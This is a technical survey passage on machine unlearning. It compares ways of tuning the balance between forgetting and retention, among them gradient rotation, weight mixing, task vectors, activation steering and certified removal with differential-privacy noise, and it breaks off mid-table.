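For image generation, the researchers removed one class at a time from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. CUP came closer than SalUn to the retrained model for three of the five classes reported, and SalUn came closer for the other two. No difference exceeded 0.3, and the experiment used a single random seed. CUP took about half as long, but it ran for 100 epochs and SalUn for 1,000, so the time comparison depends on the chosen training lengths. As $\gamma$ rose from 0.1 to 0.5, pictures of automobiles gradually became unrecognizable while other classes remained intact.

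### How well gamma predicts the result

Hwang and Lim call the effect of $\gamma$ "inherently predictable" because it is a rotation. On CIFAR-10, both measures of forgetting improved smoothly as $\gamma$ rose, while accuracy on retained and new images declined. CUP also produced more forgetting than the weighted sum at any given accuracy on the retain set. The results are good evidence that the response to $\gamma$ is monotonic on one dataset. But Hwang and Lim did not set a target level of forgetting in advance and check whether CUP reached it, and the hypervolume scores they report don't measure this.

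The rotation is predictable only as a fraction of the angle between the anchors, which changes during training. When the gradients conflict, the angle between the anchors equals 180° minus the angle between the gradients, so the update can rotate less when the conflict is stronger. The table shows the fall in forgetting loss per unit of learning rate, assuming equal loss weights and gradients of length 1.

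| Angle between gradients | Angle between anchors | Fall at $\gamma=0.5$ | Fall at $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 90° | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 127° | 53° | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 150° | 30° | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 170° | 10° | 0.02 | 0.03 |

At 170°, even the strongest setting produces only about 4% as much forgetting per step as at 127°. The setting therefore has the least effect when forgetting and retention conflict most, which is when a developer most needs to choose between them.

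When the gradients conflict, every direction between the anchors matches some weighted sum of the two gradients. In the original example, moving $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 is like raising the weight on forgetting from 0.375 to 0.625. At 170°, the same move only raises the weight from 0.496 to 0.504. Any weight outside that range would raise one of the losses, which CUP is designed to avoid. So $\gamma$ controls how improvements are divided between forgetting and retention, but the developer cannot use it to accept more damage to retention in return for more forgetting.

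Raising $\gamma$ can even reduce forgetting when the gradients do not conflict. PCGrad leaves such gradients unchanged, but CUP uses the same formula whether or not they conflict. If the retaining gradient is $(0.6,0.8)$ instead of $(-0.6,0.8)$, the anchors are 127° apart. The reduction in forgetting loss is 1.60 at $\gamma=0.5$, peaks at 1.79 near $\gamma=0.7$ and is 1.43 at $\gamma=1$. Above 0.7, raising $\gamma$ reduces both forgetting and the improvement in retention. This may be rare, since the two unlearning losses usually conflict.

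Even exact control over the losses wouldn't determine how the model behaves. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) used several gradient-based methods to make a digit classifier forget one class, and matched their forgetting losses to the retrained model's. The resulting models still produced very different outputs.

For linear regression, they derive how far the outputs end up from the retrained model's. Suppose there is one forgotten example, the retrained model's error on it is $e$, and gradient difference gives the forgetting term a weight $\rho$. The gap on that example is

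$$\frac{\rho k}{1-\rho k}\,e ,$$

where $k$ is larger when the example is less like the retained data. With $k=0.5$, raising $\rho$ from 0.5 to 1 and then 1.5 gives gaps of $0.33e$, $e$ and $3e$. Restricting the updates to a fixed set of directions replaces $k$ with a different value. If that value is 0.25, the gaps are $0.14e$, $0.33e$ and $0.6e$. Projection can therefore make the response gentler, but equal changes in the weight still produce unequal changes in output. The formula doesn't cover CUP, whose permitted directions change at every step.

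### Where a run ends

A model is Pareto-stationary if some non-negative weights $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_r$, adding up to 1, satisfy

$$\alpha_f\nabla\mathcal{L}_f+\alpha_r\nabla\mathcal{L}_r=0 .$$

This happens when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or when one of them is zero. If the losses are smooth and the parameters are unconstrained, every Pareto optimum meets this condition. A model can also meet it without being Pareto optimal, because the condition concerns only very small steps.

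Hwang and Lim prove that if CUP's parameters converge, they converge to a Pareto-stationary model. A front can contain infinitely many such models, and the theorem does not identify the one CUP reaches, which depends on the path it took. One advantage over a fixed weight is that CUP can in principle stop on a part of the front that bulges away from the origin, where a weighted sum would move on to one of the ends. But the theorem does not imply that CUP stops halfway along the front when $\gamma=0.5$, or that a higher $\gamma$ leads to a model that has forgotten more.

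PCGrad's theory has a similar gap. For two convex losses, Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad reaches either the minimum of the total loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed, which may be a poor compromise. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that this guarantee covers only two tasks.

CUP's theorem also assumes that the parameters can't move infinitely far without raising at least one loss above its starting value. Even the toy network violates this assumption, because multiplying the weights and bias that feed into one of its neurons by any positive number, and dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by the same number, leaves every prediction unchanged. The theorem describes where a run ends if it continues indefinitely, but the image classifiers trained for only five epochs.

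The proof also has a problem at the two ends of the scale, where it assumes that a small step cannot raise a loss whose first-order change is zero. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) shows for projected updates that the curvature term remains when a step is at right angles to the retaining gradient, and this term can raise the retaining loss. With a step direction of length 1, a curvature of 200 and a learning rate of 0.001, it adds 0.0001 to the loss per step, or 0.1 over a thousand such steps. *PURGE* (2026), which projects the forgetting gradient in the same way, calls every step "retain-safe", but that is true only to first order.

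Choosing any $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1 can reduce this drift, since the update then lowers both losses if the gradients are not exactly opposed and the learning rate is small enough. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) instead adds a small step along the retaining gradient to repair the damage, and gives a condition on the step size under which the retaining loss falls.

An update that preserves the average loss on retained examples can still harm some of them. Suppose two retained examples have gradients $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, so their average is $(0,1)$. To first order, a step along $(1,0)$ leaves the average loss unchanged, but it raises one example's loss as much as it lowers the other's. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) therefore makes the forgetting step orthogonal to the gradient of every example in the retain batch. This protects those examples better but leaves fewer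 directions for forgetting.

### When protecting retention blocks forgetting

Harm to retention is hardest to avoid when the model already performs well on the retained data, because the retaining gradient is then close to zero. If the gradient were exactly zero, the original model would be Pareto-stationary, and the theorem would allow CUP to stop before the model had forgotten anything.

In the earlier example with a single number $x$, any move from the original model at 0 toward complete forgetting at 1 improves forgetting and harms retention, so every point in between is Pareto-stationary. Each of these points is a possible balance between the two, but an update rule that never worsens either loss cannot move the model toward any of them.

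A real network has many parameters, and Yu and colleagues argue that noise from small batches makes exactly opposed gradients unlikely, so some room remains, though it may be very small. Suppose the forgetting gradient has length 1, the angle between the gradients is 127° as before, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the curvature is 200. If the retaining gradient also has length 1, the retaining loss falls at any learning rate below about 0.005. If the retaining gradient has length 0.01, the limit drops to about 0.000045. CUP's experiments on image classifiers used learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.001, which lie between these two limits.

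The results suggest that CUP harmed retention in practice. On CIFAR-10 its best models had an average accuracy of 97.8% on the retain set, while the retrained models had 100%. The original models had the same kind of training as the retrained ones, so they almost certainly started near 100% too. Without this damage, CUP might have forgotten much less.

*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) finds the same limit within a single weight matrix. It splits the gradient into separate directions and argues that along a direction with strong conflict, any change that improves one loss must worsen the other. *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* (2025) instead tries to reduce the conflict by steering the model toward parameters where the two gradients agree more. That could give a method such as CUP a wider range over which to rotate the update.

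The clearest evidence that forgetting can stall comes from federated learning, in which several clients train a shared model without sharing their data. *FUPareto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for removing the influence of some clients. The method first takes steps that improve forgetting and retention together. At each step it tries several step sizes, and if none improves every loss enough, it treats the model as near the Pareto front.

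FUPareto then deliberately leaves the Pareto front. It projects the forgetting gradients to be orthogonal to the remaining clients' gradients and accepts any step that improves forgetting, even if the remaining clients' losses rise. Afterward it returns to joint improvement, repeating the cycle as needed.

In one test, five of 20 clients asked to have their data removed from a CIFAR-100 image classifier. The researchers measured forgetting by an attack's success rate, with a lower rate indicating better forgetting.

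| Model | Attack success (%) | Accuracy for remaining clients (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.1 | 39.5 |
| FUGAS, an earlier method that takes only joint steps | 48.1 | 39.5 |
| FUPareto | 1.8 | 46.0 |

FUGAS kept the original accuracy but reduced the attack's success by only a quarter. FUPareto reduced it to nearly zero and also raised accuracy. Accuracy could rise because the original model was far from fully trained, at only 39.5% accuracy. A model that already fits its retain set would have much less room to improve.

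Leaving the front works only with the projection and small steps. On CIFAR-10, with three of ten clients unlearning, FUPareto kept an accuracy of 63.9% for the remaining clients. This fell to 43.6% without the projection and to 51.0% with larger steps. FUPareto also uses a preference vector that prioritizes forgetting. Replacing it with equal preferences on CIFAR-100 raised the attack's success from 5.8% to 11.1% and barely changed accuracy, from 48.9% to 49.2%. Wang and colleagues tested only those two preferences, so it is unclear whether values in between would give a developer a usable range of balances.

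## Adjusting a model after it has been unlearned

Loss weights, limits and rotation angles take effect during training, so trying a new balance requires another training run. A developer can instead train once and adjust the finished model. Trying each new balance then requires only an evaluation.

### Mixing two sets of weights

The simplest adjustment blends the model from before unlearning with the model from after it. Wang and colleagues do this in "unlearning with control", the framework in which they also compared measures of forgetting. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_u$ for the unlearned ones, the mixed model is

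$$\theta_a=(1-a)\,\theta_0+a\,\theta_u,\qquad 0\le a\le 1 .$$

Every weight moves the same fraction $a$ of the way from its old value to its new one.

The experiments used TOFU with Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, and covered four unlearning methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, and training the model to answer that it doesn't know. Extraction strength on both the forget set and the retain set changed smoothly and roughly monotonically with $a$.

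Near the original model, damage to retention grows faster than forgetting as the weights move away, so moving the weights halfway back to the original would undo about three-quarters of the damage and keep about half of the forgetting. This estimate fails once unlearning has moved the weights far from the original.

A monotonic response also makes the right value of $a$ easy to find. The developer chooses a share $\tau$ of the original retain-set score $S_r$ to keep, then looks for the most forgetting that allows it:

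$$\max\ a\quad\text{subject to}\quad S_r(\theta_a)>\tau\,S_r(\theta_0) .$$

The search halves the range with each evaluation, so ten evaluations narrow $a$ to within about 0.001. This procedure limits the measured score directly, whereas the constrained training methods limit a loss.

Wang and colleagues required the mixed models to keep at least 90% of the original score on Llama-2-7B. When the model had to forget 5% of TOFU, the mixed models from six unlearning methods kept between 86% and 94%. Some may have fallen short because the algorithm returns the last value of $a$ it tested, even if that value failed the requirement. Returning the last value that passed would be an easy correction.

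They prefer mixing to retuning for three reasons. Unlearned models are so sensitive to training settings that even intensive tuning often failed to restore the desired retention. The settings also differ between methods, while mixing works the same way for all of them. Finally, retuning requires repeating the unlearning each time.

### Comparing methods at similar retention

Mixing changed which methods looked good. The table gives extraction strength for Llama-2-7B after unlearning 5% of TOFU. The original model scored 0.77 on the forget set and 0.83 on the retain set.

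| Method | Forget set, unmixed | Retain set, unmixed | Forget set, mixed | Retain set, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| KL minimization | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.72 |

NPO had the worst forgetting score of the four methods before mixing, but afterward it was nearly level with KL minimization and far ahead of the other two. Gradient ascent had to lose almost all of its forgetting to become usable again. Its mixed model also had somewhat higher retention than the others, so the comparison is not quite even. The methods ranked the same on forgetting when Wang and colleagues varied the share of retention they required.

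The training still needs tuning when models are mixed. With gradient difference, the mixed model's forget-set score was 0.44 at a retain weight of 1, 0.09 at a weight of 4 and 0.56 at a weight of 20, although all three models had similar retain-set scores. A low weight probably damages the model so much that the mixture has to consist mostly of the original model, while a high weight produces little forgetting. Stopping KL minimization early improved both of its mixed model's scores, lowering the forget-set score from 0.10 to 0.02 and raising the retain-set score from 0.72 to 0.79.

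### Balances that mixing cannot reach

Mixing can produce only models on the straight line between the original and unlearned models. Suppose unlearning moved the weights one unit in a direction that removes the target knowledge and one unit in an unrelated direction that only does harm. Setting $a=0.5$ halves both movements, and no value of $a$ undoes the harmful one while keeping the useful one. Wang and colleagues suggest mixing only selected weights as a next step, which would let the developer also choose models off this line.

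Changing the weights linearly also may not change the model's behavior linearly. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights. If unlearning takes the weights from $(1,1)$ to $(0,0)$, the output falls from 1 to 0, but the halfway model gives 0.25 instead of 0.5. The halfway model can even be worse than both ends. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both give an output of 1, but their midpoint gives 0. Such a drop is unlikely in unlearning, which starts from the original weights and often changes them only slightly, but a developer still has to measure how the model behaves at each value of $a$.

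### Subtracting a task vector

Instead of unlearning a model and then moving back, a developer can train it to know the forget set even better and then move the original weights the opposite way. If fine-tuning on the forget set produces the weights $\theta_f$, the difference $\theta_f-\theta_0$ is called a task vector, and the new model is

$$\theta=\theta_0-\lambda\,(\theta_f-\theta_0) .$$

This is the mixing formula with $\theta_f$ in place of $\theta_u$ and $a=-\lambda$. The resulting weights therefore lie beyond the original model, where no training run has reached. The calculation needs no retain set, and changing $\lambda$ needs no further training.

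*CATA* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses task vectors to handle deletion requests that arrive one after another in CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. For each request, it computes a vector from the same original model and keeps only the largest entries. Where the vectors would change a weight in opposite directions, CATA adds up their entries to find the dominant direction, then averages only the entries in that direction. It multiplies the result by $\lambda$ and adds it to the original weights.

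As $\lambda$ rose, accuracy on the removed ImageNet classes fell and recovered less after later requests. Overall accuracy stayed fairly stable over a wide range of $\lambda$ values. An average score combining forgetting with accuracy on other data dropped when $\lambda$ became too large, and Lin and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.7$.

With that value, the loss of accuracy varied widely between datasets. Removing five ImageNet classes in turn from the larger of two CLIP models lowered its accuracy on the remaining classes from 71.7% to 70.2%. Removing five classes of CIFAR-100, which has only 100 classes, lowered it from 74.9% to 50.6%.

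The number of requests matters too. Lin and colleagues compared their rule with plain averaging of the vectors on the smaller CLIP model:

| After five requests | Plain averaging (%) | CATA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the first class removed | 16 | 0 |
| Accuracy on the fifth class removed | 34 | 2 |
| Accuracy on the remaining classes | 57.8 | 54.3 |

Under plain averaging, accuracy on the first class had been 0% right after its removal. Lin and colleagues attribute the later rise to conflicts between the vectors. Dilution could explain part of it. Averaging five vectors leaves each with a fifth of its strength, so $\lambda=0.7$ acts on each one like 0.14. CATA dilutes less because it averages only the vectors that change a given weight in the dominant direction. The higher accuracy on the remaining classes under plain averaging is also consistent with dilution. With plain averaging,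 a developer would have to raise $\lambda$ with every request to keep the earlier removals as strong.

Task vectors have done badly on language models. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on MUSE with the benchmark's own implementation. For the news articles, the score for word-for-word copying rose from 56.3 to 66.7, while the retrained model scored 19.8. For the Harry Potter books, it fell only from 99.7 to 98.9. A model that already reproduces the books has little left to learn from them, so further fine-tuning may produce a vector that contains little information about where the knowledge is. These results cover one setup, and a larger $\lambda$ might have removed more.

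### Redirecting activations in language models

LUNAR makes a language model treat questions about the forget set like questions it already declines to answer. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, collect reference prompts of that kind, such as harmful requests or questions about imaginary countries. They record the activations at a chosen layer and compute

$$r=\text{mean activation on reference prompts}-\text{mean activation on the forget set} .$$

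They then train a single weight matrix in that layer so that forget-set activations move by $r$ and retain-set activations stay the same. *TULIP* (2026) writes the shift as $c\,r$, where the positive number $c$ sets how far the activations move.

Shen and colleagues measured how far each model was from the ideal of no word overlap on forgotten answers and full overlap on retained ones. With Llama2-7B on invented business contracts, LUNAR's distance was 7.8 and the best competing method's was 22.8. On TOFU, the distances were almost equal, at 14.9 and 15.2.

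Shen and colleagues use "controllability" to mean that the model clearly says it cannot answer, in words that fit the question. The later version of the paper, *Towards Controlled LLM Unlearning*, describes control at inference time (while the model is in use). But the shift is part of the trained weights, so a user cannot adjust its strength.

The mathematics suggests a cheap way to make it adjustable. Shen and colleagues show that the training problem has an exact solution if the error is squared. Let $W_0$ be the original matrix, $H$ the layer's inputs for all forget and retain tokens, and $H_f$ the inputs for the forget tokens alone. Leaving out a small regularization term, and assuming that $H^\top H$ has an inverse, the solution for a shift of $c\,r$ is

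$$W(c)=W_0+c\,(H^\top H)^{-1}H_f^\top\mathbf{1}\,r^\top ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The change in the matrix is proportional to $c$. Mixing the original matrix with LUNAR's in the share $a$ therefore gives the same matrix as training with $c=a$. It remains to be tested whether a half-strength shift would make the model decline half as many questions or switch abruptly from answering to declining.

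### Strength settings in image generators

Image generators already have settings that work during generation. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) gives the generator pairs of prompts that differ only in an unwanted concept, such as "a picture of a man" with and without "baroque style". The average difference in activations between the paired prompts, scaled to length 1, is a steering vector $s$ for the concept.

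Subtracting a fixed multiple of $s$ works unevenly, because the concept is stronger in some prompts and in some parts of a picture. CASteer therefore measures how much of the concept each activation $h$ contains and subtracts in proportion:

$$h'=h-\beta\,(s\cdot h)\,s .$$

The method changes the concept's component from $m$ to $(1-\beta)m$. Setting $\beta=0.5$ halves the component, $\beta=1$ removes it, and $\beta=2$ reverses its sign without changing the length of $h$. Gaintseva and colleagues use $\beta=2$ throughout their main tests. They report that lower values suppress the concept less, and that higher values suppress it more on two newer generators. One version of the method changes only activations in which the component is positive.

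With that version, a detector found 7 exposed body parts in pictures generated from a set of problematic prompts, compared with 646 for the original model and 18 for the best competing method. The same $\beta$ had different effects on different concepts. Removing Van Gogh's style reduced the share of pictures in which a language model recognized it from 95% to 25%. For a living painter's style, the share fell from 80% to 5%. So $\beta$ precisely determines what happens to an activation, but a developer has to generate pictures to learn how often the concept still appears.

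*Why is Forgetting in AI So Hard?* (Singh, Dey and colleagues, 2025) argues that users should be able to adjust how strongly a model forgets a concept, because people disagree about what counts as, for example, nudity. Its method, *Concept Siever*, retrains a few components of the generator. Users can then adjust the forgetting by scaling a steering vector, without more training.

Developers can also use removable add-ons called adapters. *One dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, 2024) trains a small adapter for each concept, and developers can attach this adapter to other image generators without retraining. In tests by Gaintseva and colleagues, it left other characters almost intact but removed Snoopy less thoroughly than CASteer did. An adapter for removing Mickey Mouse also failed when the prompt asked for "a mouse from Disneyland".

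### Knowledge that comes back

If a developer can reverse an adjustment, other people may be able to reverse it too. If CASteer runs as a separate step, anyone who has the model's weights can skip it. Developers can instead build CASteer into the weights, using the version that changes every activation, but this erases the component only at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=2$ it reverses the component's sign, and reversing the sign again restores the original activation.

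Mixing has a similar weakness. Suppose a company publishes the weights of two mixtures, one with $a=0.5$ and one with $a=0.8$. Anyone who knows those values can recover the original model:

$$\theta_0=\frac{8\,\theta_{0.5}-5\,\theta_{0.8}}{3} .$$

Someone who doesn't know them can try points along the line through the two models until the forgotten answers return. To change $a$ later, the company also has to store the original weights, which still contain what it was supposed to remove.

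Even a single mixture of the original and unlearned weights may be easier to undo than the fully unlearned model, because it is closer to the original. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.500 to 0.508, and someone then compresses the model by rounding its weights to two decimals. The unlearned weight becomes 0.51, but the halfway mixture's 0.504 rounds back to the original 0.50. Shen and colleagues say rounding restores knowledge after gradient-based unlearning because the weights stay so close to the originals, and they designed LUNAR to change one matrix heavily instead. Rounding LUNAR's version of Llama2-7B to four bits per weight raised word overlap on forgotten answers from 0.007 to 0.167, but had no such effect on two other models.

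*On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) notes that removed concepts can also return to image generators, citing work that used reinforcement learning to steer a generator back to them. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) finds that researchers have rarely examined whether concept removal survives later fine-tuning. A developer who offers several unlearning strengths would need to test for recovery at each one, since a pass at full strength does not show that a weaker setting is safe.

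## Control settings that carry a formal guarantee

Developers can predict little from a loss weight, rotation angle or mixing share until they have calibrated it. To know a setting's effect in advance, they need a theorem that links it to a property of the finished model for every forget set that meets conditions they can check beforehand. HAMU and CUP don't provide this, because their guarantees cover only one small step at a time. Certified unlearning gives a guarantee for the whole procedure.

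### What epsilon promises

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, call removal certified if it meets the condition from differential privacy: for every set $T$ of possible models,

$$P(\text{unlearned}\in T)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(\text{retrained}\in T)+\delta ,$$

and the same holds with the two models swapped. The developer chooses $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

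Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that the developer unlearned the data or never used it. With $\delta=0$, inspecting the model can raise the probability they assign to either possibility to at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, which is 73% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 52% at $\varepsilon=0.1$, for any forget set.

A model can have parameters close to the retrained ones and still reveal what was deleted. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which only one training example affects a certain weight. Retraining without that example leaves the weight at exactly zero, so even a tiny leftover value reveals that the example was in the training data. Adding enough random noise can hide the leftover value.

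Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, use the standard formula for Gaussian noise. If unlearning brings the parameters within a distance $\gamma$ of the retrained ones, the developer adds noise to every parameter with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

which is valid for $\varepsilon$ below 1. The guarantee compares the result with a retrained model that has the same noise.

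### A one-number example

Suppose a model is a single number, the average of 100 values between 0 and 1, and one person asks the developer to delete their value. Removing a value changes the average by at most 0.01. If the developer only adds noise to the original average, without recomputing it, then $\gamma=0.01$. The table uses $\delta=10^{-4}$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Standard deviation of the noise | Rise in expected squared error |
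|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.054 | 0.003 |
| 0.4 | 0.109 | 0.012 |
| 0.2 | 0.217 | 0.047 |
| 0.1 | 0.434 | 0.189 |

Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the noise and quadruples the error. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the noise is nearly half as wide as the range of values, so the average is almost useless.

With more data, the same guarantee requires less noise. With 10,000 values, $\gamma$ is 0.0001 and the noise at $\varepsilon=0.1$ is 0.004. A better unlearning step also reduces the noise. In this example, the developer can subtract the deleted value and recompute the average exactly, which makes $\gamma$ zero and the noise unnecessary.

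### A budget for deletions

Guo and colleagues apply this idea to linear classifiers. They remove an example with one Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss on the remaining data to estimate where retraining would end up:

$$w^{-}=w^{*}+H^{-1}\Delta .$$

Here $w^{*}$ is the original model, $H$ is the curvature matrix, and $\Delta$ is the deleted example's contribution to the gradient. The step is exact for least-squares regression, but for logistic regression it leaves an error that shrinks as the training set grows.

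To hide this error, they add a random linear term to the loss during the original training. If the term's coefficients have standard deviation $\sigma$, the model has a budget of

$$\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}}$$

for accumulated error. Each deletion uses up some of the budget, and the developer retrains when it runs out. With $\sigma=1$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-4}$, the budget is 0.228. If each deletion used 0.001, the model could handle 228 of them, or 114 at $\varepsilon=0.5$.

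In one test, the researchers trained linear classifiers to recognize ten kinds of scene in a million images, using features from a network trained on public data. Adding enough noise to support more than 10,000 deletions at $\varepsilon=1$ lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Removal took 0.48 seconds, while training took 124 seconds. But the model loses that accuracy even if nobody asks for a deletion, and the guarantee doesn't cover the images used to train the feature network.

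The error bound is also loose. Guo and colleagues compute it from the data, which makes it several orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case bound, but it is still much larger than the true error. The developer therefore adds more noise than necessary or retrains too early. Removing unusual examples, such as oddly shaped digits, uses up more of the budget than removing typical ones.

### How many examples a model can forget

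In *Remember What You Want to Forget*, Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) define deletion capacity as the largest number of training examples a developer can remove while the model's expected loss on new data stays within 0.01 of the best possible.

One way to unlearn is to train with differential privacy, so that no small group of examples affects the model much and deleting them requires no change to the model. With $n$ training examples and $d$ parameters, this gives a capacity of roughly $n/\sqrt{d}$. For convex losses, Sekhari and colleagues reach about $n/d^{1/4}$ by using the deleted examples. With a million examples and 10,000 parameters, these capacities are 10,000 and 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, worked out the exact limits of the first approach. *The Utility and Complexity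 of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) later achieved a capacity that doesn't shrink as the number of parameters grows, for forget sets that resemble the rest of the data.

Sekhari and colleagues also show why unlearning with a perfect certificate can make a model less accurate. Suppose a developer estimates a fair coin's chance of heads from 1,000 flips, 500 of them heads, and then receives requests to delete 100 of the heads. Exact unlearning lowers the estimate from 50% to 400 out of 900, or 44%. The unlearned model matches the retrained one perfectly, so $\varepsilon=0$, but both are less accurate than the original.

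Their method doesn't need the training data at deletion time, but it needs some stored statistics. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that the model and the deleted examples are not always enough for unlearning. For example, the datasets {1, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 9} both have a median of 5, but deleting the 1 changes the medians to 5.5 and 7. A procedure given only the original median and the deleted 1 can't distinguish the two datasets, so its answer must be off by at least 0.75 for one of them. A developer who wants a certificate may therefore have to keep more information about the training data than ordinary training does.

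### Noisy gradients and neural networks

Another family of methods continues training on the remaining data and adds noise to the updates. Neel and colleagues introduced a version in 2021. In the one-number example, a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.05 on the squared error closes a tenth of the gap to the retrained average. After 22 steps, the gap falls from at most 0.01 to at most 0.001, so the developer needs only a tenth of the noise. More steps therefore take more computing time but preserve more accuracy. According to *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025), Neel and colleagues' guarantees cover weakly convex losses, and Hu and colleagues object that the method requires keeping all the training data.

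Guo and colleagues' mechanism does not support non-convex losses, which neural networks have. Hu and colleagues extend certified unlearning to such losses in continual learning, where a model learns tasks one after another and a developer may later have to remove an early task. Each round of training adds a penalty for moving away from the previous parameters, with weight $\lambda$.

Their simplest method makes no correction. It relies on later tasks to wash out the deleted one and covers what remains with noise. If the model has since learned $k$ tasks that it still keeps, the deleted task's remaining influence is at most

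$$\frac{L}{\lambda}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}\right)^{k},$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope of the loss and $\mu$ its smallest curvature. With $\lambda=\mu=1$, the bound halves with every later task. The theorem also allows negative curvature, as in a neural network, provided that $\lambda$ is larger than $-\mu$. But with $\lambda=1$ and $\mu=-0.5$, the bound doubles with every later task, and so does the noise. The proof also assumes that the parameters stay in a limited region and that each round of training reaches its minimum.

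A more accurate method stores curvature information for each task and uses it to correct the model. Hu and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-100, split into 30 tasks, training only a three-layer classifier on top of a pretrained network.

| Method | Guaranteed distance from retraining | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.0899 | 0.0465 |
| Curvature correction | 0.0222 | 0.0040 |

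Noise is proportional to the guaranteed distance, so the corrected model received more than five times as much noise as it needed. A developer can't use the actual distance instead, because measuring it requires retraining. The corrected model was still nearly as accurate as a retrained one. Correction took 269 seconds and retraining took 951, but correction used six times as much GPU memory.

Certificates are also harder to obtain for models with many parameters. Every parameter gets noise, so the total length of the noise grows with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. It is about 650 times the noise on one parameter for this classifier, which has some 420,000 parameters, and about 84,000 times for a seven-billion-parameter language model. The harm depends on how sensitive the loss is to the noise, but this growth helps explain why certificates have not reached large language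 models.

Some researchers weaken the guarantee instead. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) requires it to hold for most datasets rather than all. In *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) protect only against an attacker who can access the data the system stores, and give an exact unlearning method of this kind for linear classification.

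None of these guarantees shows how much knowledge a model has lost, because even a retrained model may know some of what the forget set contained. A certificate is therefore much better suited to a privacy request than to removing weapons knowledge. It also guarantees only the forgetting in advance, so the developer still has to measure the loss of accuracy.

### ConMU's noise without a certificate

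Liu and colleagues' ConMU also lets a developer set a noise level, but it adds the noise to the forget-set images rather than to the model's parameters. The model then trains further on the noisy images and part of the retain set. No theorem connects the noise level to a distance from the retrained model, so a noise level of 4 does not correspond to any value of $\varepsilon$.

Its other two modules control how long unlearning takes. One leaves out training examples on which the model's error is unusually high or low. The other trains a helper model on the retain set for a few epochs and trains the unlearned model to imitate the helper's predictions.

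Liu and colleagues varied one module at a time on CIFAR-10. Using 25% of the data instead of 5% raised test accuracy from 75.1% to 81.0% and running time from 39 to 65 seconds. At the top of the range, using another 10% of the data added 40 seconds and improved accuracy by only 1.4%.

Raising the noise level from 0 to 2 increased the privacy score by 4.2%, from 0.707 to 0.737, and lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 80.6%. Raising it from 8 to 10 increased the score by 3.2% and lowered accuracy from 79.6% to 78.2%. The same relative gain in privacy therefore lowered accuracy about three times as much at the top of the scale as at the bottom. These figures are useful for calibration, but they hold for one model and one dataset.

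The privacy score is also a mixed measure. It equals $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the sum of the relative gaps between the unlearned and retrained models in forget-set accuracy, retain-set accuracy and membership inference attack results. The score can therefore fall because the unlearned model became less accurate on the retain set, and a developer can't calculate it without retraining.

### How much data to delete

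Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, attach a guarantee to the training data instead of the model. Their developer wants to remove a whole population, such as profane comments, and asks how many of its examples to delete before retraining. Let $p_1$ be the unwanted distribution, $p_2$ the one to keep and $p$ the distribution of the edited data. The developer chooses $a$ and $b$ and requires

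$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1\Vert p)\ge a\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p_2\Vert p)\le b .$$

KL divergence measures how badly the second distribution predicts samples from the first.

For Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, the Pareto front has an exact formula. If $K=\mathrm{KL}(p_1\Vert p_2)$, the smallest possible $b$ is

$$b=\left(\sqrt{a}-\sqrt{K}\right)^2\quad\text{for } a\ge K .$$

Below $K$, removal need not cost anything, because choosing $p=p_2$ already gives $a=K$ and $b=0$.

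Suppose both distributions have variance 1, with means of 0 for $p_1$ and 2 for $p_2$, so $K=2$. The developer has 1,000 examples of each, deletes some from $p_1$ at random and fits a Gaussian with variance 1 to the rest. On average, the results are:

| Unwanted examples deleted | Mean of the fitted Gaussian | Distance from $p_1$ | Distance from $p_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
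| 500 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
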